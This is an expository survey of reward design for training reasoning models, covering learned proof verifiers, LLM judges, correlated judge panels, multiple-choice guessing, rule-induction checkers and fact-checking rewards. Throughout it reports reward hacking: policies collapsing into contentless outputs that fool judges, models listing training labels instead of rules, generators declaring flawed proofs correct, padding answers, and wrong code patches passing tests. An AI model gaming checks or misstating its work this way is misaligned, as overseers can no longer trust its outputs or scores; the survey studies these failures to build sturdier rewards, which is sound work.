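DeepSeek had avoided learned rewards for reasoning in R1, partly because it expected the policy to exploit them. A proof has no final answer to compare, though, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, returned to a learned reward for proofs in ordinary language. They built it in stages:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a model write and revise attempts. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
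2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the true score is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the output has the right format.
3. Mathematicians then graded the verifier's critiques, according to whether the faults existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades.
4. They continued training the verifier with its earlier reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.
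5. They trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as its reward.
6. They used the verifier to label the generator's new proofs, trained a better verifier on those labels and repeated the cycle.

Stage 3 is necessary because a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 would earn the full reward of 1 in stage 2 even if it invented the faults it lists. With the meta-verifier's grade in the reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so some of the rise may come from critiques that suit its grading without being better.

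The mathematicians' scores apply to the whole argument, unlike labels based on answers. On this scale, a perfect verifier would probably give a score of 1 to A, 0.5 to C because of its arithmetic slip, and 0 to B and D. For this problem, these scores produce the same GRPO advantages as the ten-point marking scheme.

The generator also has to assess its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and evaluate it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore changed its reward to

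R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the grade for its self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets 0. Some possible outcomes are:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | Accurate | 1 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Accurate, with real faults | 0.62 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | Accurate, with real faults | 0.24 |
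| Fatal flaw (0) | Right score, invented faults | 0 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | Claims the proof is complete | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw is better than denying it, but repairing the proof before submitting it earns far more.

Labelling new proofs by hand became slow as the errors grew subtler. In stage 6, the verifier therefore writes many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks those that report faults. The proof receives the lowest score from any critique if the meta-verifier confirms enough critiques with that score. If it confirms no reported faults, the proof receives a perfect score of 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are dropped from the dataset. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. However, if every critique misses a flaw, the proof gets a perfect label and the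 next verifier learns to accept the flaw.

For the hardest problems, the finished system kept a pool of proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. According to mathematicians who marked the results, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. The contest results don't measure the benefit of the second check separately from that of the search.

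### Learning to solve by learning to judge

If judging requires mathematical skill, training a model to judge might also make it better at solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), using three small Qwen2.5 models and about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model learned to solve the problems from a reward for correct answers. A second copy also generated solutions but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether they were right. Half the solutions in each batch to be judged were correct, so always giving the same verdict would earn only half the possible reward. A third copy alternated between the two tasks.

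The table shows average accuracy in solving problems from six benchmarks, in percent, with the average length of a response in tokens.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 (1,604 tokens) | 21.7 (1,227 tokens) | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 (3,273 tokens) | 29.5 (1,936 tokens) | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 (4,458 tokens) | 38.4 (1,152 tokens) | 40.3 |

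The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems on average as those trained to solve them, with much shorter reasoning. Chen and colleagues think these models notice mistakes sooner and do less needless checking. As evidence, they gave the 7-billion-parameter models partial solutions with inserted errors, and the one trained to judge recovered most often. At that size, the model trained to judge scored higher on MATH-500 than the one trained to solve (74.7% versus 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% versus 18.1%).

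Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve does not make a model a better judge. This holds for the smallest model, which judged another model's solutions with 45.6% accuracy before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. For the largest, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so learning to solve helped almost as much as learning to judge.

In the paper's notation, the judge receives the question and the submitted solution but not the reasoning trace that came before it. A judge that sees little more than a result must solve much of the problem itself, which would help explain why the skill transfers. The experiments don't establish that the judge learned to find invalid steps behind right answers, because its labels came from the answers.

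### Policies that exploit the judge

A judge may do well on ordinary solutions and still fail on text that no honest solver would submit. Gupta and Joshi collect several experiments on this problem. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%, though all three models are now old. Larger judges were not reliably safer. When a policy trained against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs turned into the same contentless text.

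Collapse of this kind depends partly on chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), Li, Wu and Liu repeated a training run on MATH with ten random seeds, and the policy collapsed in five. It mostly ended up submitting empty outputs, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. GRPO can reinforce such behavior very quickly because it gives a large advantage to a lone success in a group, and an empty response is much easier to repeat than a correct derivation.

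Writing reasons before a score does not prevent a policy from exploiting the judge. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned judge that wrote its reasoning, and the reward stopped tracking true accuracy at around step 450. A judge that gave only a score did not fail this way. In a study of open-ended tasks, policies exploited judges without reasoning at every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used for evaluation, which made the failure harder to detect.

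Li, Wu and Liu tried to repair their judge by fine-tuning it on the inputs it had wrongly accepted. Over ten training runs, the mean number of wrongly rewarded responses fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. None of the eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets happened again with the repaired judge. But a new search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The training results also come from a single pair of policy and judge.

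Zhao and colleagues added truncated solutions, labelled as incorrect, to a judge's training data. This reduced the judge's acceptance rate for their contentless responses to 0.1%, but they tested it only on a fixed set. A policy in training keeps producing new responses, so the error rate may not stay low.

### Stronger solvers and larger panels

The judge can also miss more errors as the policy improves, even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker solver often contradicted itself, whereas the stronger one tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

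If this judge accepted 95% of right solutions from either solver, the average reward would be 0.63 higher for right solutions than for wrong ones with the weak solver, but only 0.12 higher with the strong one. This compares different models, though, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured the same decline as one policy improves in training.

Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

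k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The human annotators also disagreed on some of the items, but difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. A test in which the judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar result, at 2.0 effective votes.

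A policy that finds an error most of the judges share would therefore earn almost as much reward from the panel as from one faulty judge. DeepSeek's 64 critiques may have a similar weakness because they all come from one model, although its verifier was trained specifically to find faults in proofs.

Established methods for weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that models the judges' shared errors and beats majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

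## Tasks governed by logical or factual rules

Judges' errors do the most damage on tasks where one bad step invalidates the whole argument. A legal deduction fails if it misreads a single condition, and a medical explanation fails if it rests on a false fact. Such tasks also tend to have few possible answers, often just yes or no, so a bad argument frequently reaches the right answer.

### One flaw in twenty steps

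Suppose that an answer depends on all 20 steps of a rationale, and that a judge assesses each step separately. The judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, catches 80% of bad ones, and accepts a rationale only if it flags nothing. If its errors are independent, the chances of acceptance are

sound rationale: 0.95²⁰ = 0.36

rationale with one bad step: 0.95¹⁹ × 0.20 = 0.075

The judge rejects almost two-thirds of the sound rationales and accepts about one in thirteen of the flawed ones. If a tenth of the policy's rationales are sound and the rest have one flaw each, about 65% of the rationales the judge accepts are flawed.

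A more lenient judge doesn't solve the problem. One that flags only 1% of good steps but catches only half of the bad ones accepts 82% of sound rationales and 41% of those with one flaw. Averaging the verdicts on the steps is even worse. With the original judge, a sound rationale would score 0.95 on average and one with a single flaw 0.91, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score (about 0.05).

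In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. A judge that misunderstands a notation may flag every line that uses it, so the false alarms fall on fewer rationales and more of the sound ones pass. But a judge that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again.

### Plausible wording

The argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds reasonable and has a true conclusion, but it is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. The mistake is obvious in an argument of the same form: "All whales are mammals, and some mammals live on land, so some whales live on land."

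A judge that already accepts the conclusion about roses has little reason to look for the gap. The wording doesn't reveal it either, since "so" and "therefore" are as common in bad arguments as in good ones. *MARCH* (2026), which trains models to check their own claims, argues that judges tend to assess whether a response is coherent instead of whether the evidence supports it. Translating the argument into formal logic would expose the gap if the translation is accurate.

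Replacing roses with whales is a useful test because a valid argument form stays valid whatever its terms refer to. A checker can test answers the same way by changing the names in a problem.

### Few possible answers

On a yes/no question, guessing alone gives an unsound rationale the right answer half the time. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model this kind of luck for questions with n options. The probability that unsound reasoning ends in the right option is

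(1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason, such as the alternatives being obviously wrong. The result is the success rate of unsound rationales, which is β in Wen and colleagues' theorem.

If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the probability is 0.425 with four options and 0.35 with ten. Extra options reduce only the guessing term. With four options, making the wrong ones more tempting, so that s falls to 0.3, lowers the probability to 0.275.

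Both changes reduced the share of responses with a right answer but flawed reasoning. Going from two options to ten reduced it from 24.1% to 9.5%, and better wrong options on medical questions reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 assessed the answers and reasoning in sampled responses, and people then checked its verdicts. The reductions may only mean that bad reasoning led to wrong answers more often, rather than that the reasoning improved. This is still useful, because training can then penalise the bad reasoning.

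Guo and colleagues studied the wrong options separately by reducing ten-option questions to two options and varying which wrong one they kept. They measured a wrong option's strength by how often a model picked it when answering incorrectly. The table shows percent accuracy on a test with ten options per question.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest wrong option | 49.4 | 39.9 |
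| Two options, random wrong option | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Two options, strongest wrong option | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All ten options | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak options were clearly harmful. With them, the model soon answered most training questions correctly on every attempt, and its responses became shorter. The strongest option was less than a point better than a random one, so avoiding weak options matters more than finding the strongest.

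Training with ten options reduces lucky guesses, but part of its advantage comes from the policy adapting to the number of options it sees. On a test with two options per question, the Qwen model scored 77.6% after training with two options and 68.7% after training with ten.

Guo and colleagues then built a procedure to improve the wrong options in a medical dataset. In each of seven rounds, a model writes a new wrong option, which replaces the weakest existing one if it attracts more wrong answers. The procedure also rejects candidates that mean the same as the right answer, such as "Thiamine" when the answer is "Vitamin B1". Of 5,000 sampled questions, 4.4% had at least one such candidate, and without this check the reward would have penalised correct answers.

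After training on questions with improved options, Qwen averaged 42.6% accuracy on five medical benchmarks and Llama averaged 51.9%, compared with 40.9% and 49.5% after training on the original questions. Removing the options and asking for short answers, a remedy similar to Microsoft AI's, gave 40.8% and 50.5%. Better options therefore produced small gains of 1.7 and 2.4 points over training on the originals. The paper emphasises gains of more than 3 points, but these are relative to the untrained models.

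### Labels in place of a rule

A policy can pass the check without doing the reasoning even on some logical tasks with unlimited possible answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied rule induction, the task of finding a general rule from labelled examples. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and labels each train with its direction of travel. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to write a short logical rule such as "A train goes east if it has a red car."

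Many different rules can be correct, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the problem and tests whether the resulting labels are right, instead of comparing the answer with a reference. The answer "train0 goes east" passes this test even though it contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 such problems to a range of models, mostly from 2025. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest problems, or 74%, and found a real rule on only 3%. A checker that tested only the labels would have given GPT-5 Nano a success rate of about three-quarters on those 250 problems. The full GPT-5 listed labels on four of the 1,000 problems.

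Some lists were harder to recognise. In one response, GPT-5 wrote a list in the form of a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another, and so on through the eastbound trains. A judge that checked only the form might accept it.

More reasoning effort made GPT-5 Mini list labels more often. It did so on none of the problems at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. More effort also helped it solve more problems properly, and the share of the hardest 250 for which it gave a real rule rose from 8% to 44%.

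All the models that listed labels had gone through RLVR, although this is only probable for OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods. No model without RLVR listed labels. Two versions of the open model Olmo 3 had gone through RLVR and never listed labels, so it doesn't always have this effect. The later Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR, listed them on 13 problems.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. They rewarded one copy using the original checker and the other using a repaired one that works as follows:

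1. The model writes its rule for the original problem.
2. A program gives every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1, for example. Colours and other properties stay the same.
3. The checker applies the model's rule to the renamed trains.

After the trains are renamed, the rule "A train goes east if it has a red car" still gives the right labels, but "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. The original and renamed problems are logically equivalent, so renaming can't reduce the reward for a rule based on the trains' properties.

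With the original checker, the policy's reward kept rising, but its score on renamed problems stopped improving at about step 250. The difference reached about 3.5 points by the end, but stayed near zero with the repaired checker. The runs differed only in the reward, so the faulty checker caused the listing in this case. The experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle.

Renaming removes only the shortcuts that depend on names. A policy could describe each eastbound train in full ("a red car with three wheels, or a long blue car with a roof, or…"), and this list would still work after renaming because the trains' properties don't change. Testing the rule on new trains would catch it, just as 12/24 exposes the flaw in cancelling digits. Both checks apply to the submitted rule, so a rule can pass them even if the rationale that led to it is unsound.

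Even a reward for correct steps may not teach a general method. Zhu and colleagues also tested their small model on stories, some of them easy, with combinations of length and clutter that were not included in its reinforcement learning. In deduction, finding rules and drawing analogies, the model improved roughly 50% to 70% as much on these stories as on those with combinations that were included. In abduction, it performed worse on these stories, on average, than it had before reinforcement learning.

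### A false reason for a true answer

Factual rules raise a different problem, because a coherent argument can rest on a false claim. For example, a model might answer the question "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" with "Yes, because the air is hotter there." The answer is right, but mountain air is usually colder, and water boils at a lower temperature there because the air pressure is lower.

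An answer check gives this response full reward, as it would for "Yes, because the air pressure is lower there." A likelihood reward would also be high, since the response begins with the right answer. The response doesn't contradict itself, so a judge that looks only for inconsistencies will miss the error. A judge can catch it only if it already knows that mountain air is colder or has a source that states it.

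Gupta and Joshi point out that such a response is a false positive only if the reward is supposed to measure reasoning, since the answer is correct and only the reasoning is wrong.

Other questions could discourage the false reason. If hot air made water boil at a lower temperature, it would do so in a hot desert compared with a cold one at the same air pressure. It doesn't, so a policy that applied the false reason to that question would lose reward. But this requires the training set to include such a question and the policy to use the same reason for both questions. It might not, because a model can answer each question from memory and attach whatever explanation sounds right.

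### Medical questions

False reasoning from a model matters more when a doctor may act on it. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model with 32 billion parameters, first on about 140,000 written-out examples of medical reasoning and then with GRPO on multiple-choice questions only. The reward was 1 for the right option, with extra terms for format, length and repetition.

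None of these terms depends on whether a medical claim is true. Adly and colleagues report that the model could choose the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but they don't measure how often this happened. They partly blame GRPO for treating all paths to a right answer alike, but this results from the reward they chose. GRPO can use any reward, including one that depends on the reasoning steps.

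The length term favoured short responses when the answer was right and long ones when it was wrong, to encourage further thought on hard questions. The policy began to repeat phrases, which increased its score, so the developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and from 86.9% to 87.1% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA, which mostly tests recall of facts. These scores depend only on the chosen options, so they don't measure whether the explanations became more accurate.

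### Checking claims against documents

A reward can check a text against outside documents. This is most common for long answers to factual questions, where no short reference answer exists. Training on mathematics and code seems to do little for factual accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that search results supported 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Both models are now old.

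Their own method, developed at Meta, splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

where B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also limits very short answers. A single supported claim earns only 0.5 from the first term, while an answer with support for 40 of its 50 claims earns 0.78.

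The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over six sets of factual questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the answer over one from the untrained model.

| Terms in the reward | Claims with support (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
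| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the best factual scores and the least useful answers, because the policy learned to add true statements that didn't address the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely prevented this. All the results come from automatic evaluation. The reward and the final factual scores used the same claim-checking method, but different models did the checking.

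The method checks only the answer, so if the rationale includes the false claim "the air is hotter there" and the answer is just "Yes", the method misses the error. *CheckRLM* (2026) checks the reasoning itself. It extracts factual claims from the rationale, retrieves documents and has a model rewrite any errors. It corrects the rationale instead of rewarding it, but a reward could use the same extraction step.

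The model that checks a claim can also be swayed by the surrounding argument. *MARCH* prevents this by hiding the original response from that model. One model writes the response, a second breaks it into claims that can be checked, and a third answers questions about those claims from the documents alone. For the boiling-water response, the third model might have to answer "How does the air temperature on a mountain compare with that at sea level?" If it answers "colder", the claim fails.

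Searching takes time, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the check from about two minutes per response to under five seconds by running its parts in parallel on 32 graphics processors. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using checklists of facts and a trained model of truthfulness, both of which take about 20 hours to prepare. Without parallel processing, its check took 57 seconds, compared with 235 seconds for a standard method that made about 33 searches. However, a checklist can't help with claims that nobody anticipated, and a policy might exploit the truthfulness model, which is another learned scorer.

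### One contradiction and no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They argue that partial credit encourages a policy to raise its reward slightly by changing its style.

If each claim in a response has a 5% chance of being false, a response with 20 claims has no errors 36% of the time, and one with five claims has none 77% of the time. A policy could therefore improve its reward by writing less, or by writing "I don't know", which contradicts nothing. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this.

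The training seems to have worked. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On short questions where the model could decline to answer, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the model had to guess, it was still about as accurate as before, so it had mainly learned when to abstain. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when trained with a reward based on the share of supported claims.

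This comparison conflicts somewhat with Meta's result, in which the relevance term kept answers useful. The two studies used different models and questions, and the weaker reward in the second study may not have guarded against unhelpful answers as effectively. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses both methods as baselines, describes the detail and relevance terms as protection against degenerate solutions such as very short responses.

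### A full solution as the source

For many questions, a worked solution is the most useful source. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images, including mathematics problems with diagrams. The judge, a larger model from the same Qwen family, receives a complete reference solution instead of only the final answer. Unlike the checkers that match each step with a known solution, it can in principle accept a different valid method.

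In one example, the model was asked to count the horses in a photograph and correctly answered four. Its rationale left out a horse on the far left and included a nonexistent pink horse behind a fence, so the total was still correct. Someone checking only the answer would miss both errors, which a description of where the four horses stand can reveal.

Lu and colleagues collected 30,000 responses with right answers and faulty reasoning, and measured how many of them the judge rejected:

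| What the judge received | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| No reference | 46 |
| Final answer | 50 |
| Full solution | 82 |

Giving the judge the final answer hardly helped, as expected when every response already has the right answer. With the full solution, a judge about seven times larger also scored 82%, so the extra information mattered more than the judge's size.

The comparison favours the full solution, though, because Lu and colleagues built the test from responses that the same judge had already rejected with the solution in its prompt. They kept only those that the larger judge rejected too. The first judge then accepted 18% of them on a second assessment, so its verdicts are not very stable. Human reviewers inspected 1,000 of the responses and confirmed errors in 95.8%. The test contains no sound rationales, so it doesn't measure how often the judge rejects good reasoning.

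During training, 8.9% of all samples had the right answer but faulty reasoning. Giving the judge only the final answer reduced the policy's average score on eight benchmarks from 66.7% to 64.7%. This drop is modest, but larger than the drop from removing any other part of the method.

Another experiment tested the harm more directly by fine-tuning the model on responses that all had right answers but sometimes had faulty reasoning. When the share with faulty reasoning rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on one mathematics benchmark and from 63.1% to 61.3% on another. Accuracy hardly changed on a test of high-resolution images. Faulty reasoning seems to do the most harm when the answer depends on several steps.

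The reference solutions may also be unsound, since a model wrote them and the judge selected the best from those with the right answer. If the reference mentions a horse that is not there, the judge may penalise a correct description.

### Missing and mistaken sources

Documents often contain nothing about a claim, and the rewards handle this silence in opposite ways:

| What the documents contain | Effect on Meta's accuracy term | Effect on the contradiction reward |
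|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim | Raises it | None |
| Evidence against the claim | Lowers it | Reduces it to 0 |
| Nothing relevant | Lowers it | None |

If an article explains boiling points at altitude but doesn't mention air temperature, the claim "the air is hotter there" passes the contradiction test. Meta's method would count that claim as unsupported, but it would do the same to a true but obscure fact. A policy rewarded for passing the contradiction test can learn to make claims that are hard to look up. Under Meta's method, it can learn to repeat what is easy to find.

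Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping any training question for which they found fewer than three documents. This makes the reward more reliable, but the policy gets no training on the subjects where sources are scarcest. *CheckRLM* doesn't protect against errors on those subjects either, because it leaves the reasoning unchanged when the documents contain nothing relevant.

A wrong or misleading source is worse, because the reward then favours the error. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of the question "When was the novel 1984 written?" The retrieved document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the model answers that Orwell wrote the book that year. By the paper's account, he wrote it in 1948.

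Their reward model therefore assesses each sentence of an answer in three stages. It judges whether the documents support the sentence, reasons about what this implies, and then judges whether the sentence is true. The last judgment can also draw on information from the model's training. If an answer repeats a website's claim that mountain air is hotter because it is closer to the sun, the model can find that the website supports the sentence and still judge it false.

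The training data contained 93,000 labelled sentences and came from questions to a Chinese search engine. One annotator marked whether the documents supported each sentence, and another researched whether it was true and wrote a short reason. The model first learned to imitate these assessments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts on truth and, at half the weight, on support. About 87% of the sentences were true, so a model could score well by calling every sentence true. Ma and colleagues added a bonus for catching false sentences. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at finding them.

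The finished model is still weak at detecting false sentences. Its F1 score for them was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model trained only on truth labels. It identified the worst of several answers to the same question 37% of the time, compared with 35% for the label-only model. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time, since there were usually four answers.

Even so, it helped in training when combined with a second model that compared answers for usefulness. The table shows how many answers GPT-4.1 judged entirely correct.

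| Reward | Difficult search questions (of 94) | Questions about news (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness | 53 | 76 |
| Truth | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

On the difficult questions, the reward for truth alone added only two correct answers, fewer than the reward for usefulness. These questions came from cases where at least one earlier answer contained an error, so they are a harder test of whether the reward model can detect when a source has misled the policy. For these questions, GPT-4.1 received examples of wrong answers with the errors marked. It received no such examples for the news questions, so it may have missed false sentences there that the reward model also missed.

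## Checking answers and running tests, and the errors checkers make

Judging reasoning is error-prone, so an alternative is to reward only the answer and concentrate on checking it well. Persuasive reasoning then doesn't raise the reward, and developers can measure the checker's errors by giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong. The drawback is that invalid reasoning gets the same reward as valid reasoning when it reaches the right answer, as when a policy reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Accepting that answer is not a checker error, because the checker errs only when it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative).

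### How checkers compare answers

A mathematical checker first has to find the answer, usually by searching the response for a box or a pair of tags. It then tidies the text and compares it with the reference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes one design with three comparisons, each tried if the one before it fails:

1. Are the two strings identical?
2. Are the two numbers equal to within 0.01%?
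3. Does algebra software find the two expressions equal?

For "Simplify 16/64", string comparison accepts only "1/4", while a numerical comparison also accepts 0.25. A checker based on mathematical equality should even accept the original fraction, "16/64", since it equals 1/4. One checker that Xin tested accepted all 2,062 unreduced answers it received. Accepting unreduced answers is reasonable for most problems but wrong for this one, which asks for the simplified form.

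For code, the checker runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It catches only the mistakes that those inputs expose. In Lambert's Fibonacci example, a function that stored the answers for 0, 1 and 10 would pass all three tests.

Some problems can be checked without a reference answer. A completed Sudoku, for example, is right if it follows the rules and keeps the given numbers. In *ReSyn*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent puzzles and write code to generate random examples of each and code to check solutions. A judge model kept only puzzles whose code could test a solution directly or compute the answer with an algorithm. After a further filter for difficulty, 418 kinds of puzzle remained.

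Training on 16,000 of these problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 65.9% to 75.2% on a set of varied reasoning tasks, a relative gain of 14%. When the reference answers came from a model's own reasoning instead of code, the gain was only 4%. Code can reliably check answers to a puzzle even when the model that wrote the code could not solve the puzzle in words.

### Medicine, law and other subjects

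Many exam questions have answers that a simple rule can't check. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* estimates that 60.3% of its mathematics problems have a single numerical answer, but only 45.4% of its questions across many subjects have an answer that simple. Its multi-subject data came from 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The researchers removed the wrong options, so the policy had to write an answer and a model had to compare it with the expert's answer.

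The checking model reads the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response, then writes 1 or 0. The reward is either this verdict or the probability the model assigns to 1. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts had an agreement score above 0.86 with GPT-4o's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter checker on 160,000 of the larger Qwen model's verdicts. The responses it judged came from a policy in training, so they included the awkward formatting that occurs in practice.

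On the multi-subject test, the policy scored 15.0% before training, 23.1% after fine-tuning on the answers, and 24.2% after reinforcement learning with a rule that searched for the reference text. Policies trained with a checking model did better and beat much larger general models by as much as 8 points. However, the 72-billion-parameter model used to train the small checker also graded the test, so a policy that learned to exploit errors the two models share would score too high.

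### Right answers that checkers reject

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they reject many right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers against GPT-4o's verdicts in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. They rejected more right answers from stronger policies than from weaker ones, because the stronger policies solved problems whose answers are difficult to compare.

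In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that one checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were answers containing ordinary words, formatting such as missing spaces, and differences in notation, for example an interval where the reference answer has an inequality.

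Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any checker that rejects such a rewrite is wrong and no second opinion is needed. Other rewrites deliberately changed the answer. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite in total and produced 307,420 verdicts. Each checker's score below covers only the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted (%) |
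|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeekMath | 95.2 |
| Three comparisons in turn | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, set to read typeset formulas | 79.9 |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8 |

The last two rows are the same software with different settings, yet their results differed on about half of all pairs. With the typeset setting, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Difficult mathematics was rarely the cause of the disagreements. The checker with three comparisons never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, but it crashed or ran out of time on the other 12.7%.

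That checker also made the serious error of accepting some wrong answers. If the reference answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%. Below 10,000, it accepted none of them. These percentages are not error rates for a training run, because they depend on the rewrites that Xin chose, and real responses won't contain those rewrites in the same proportions.

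### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Test suites more often err by accepting wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tasks in which a model has to repair real software. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, an attacker allowed repeated attempts got a patch known to be wrong past the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The attacker also succeeded on at least 25% of the tasks from R2E-Gym, which developers use for training.

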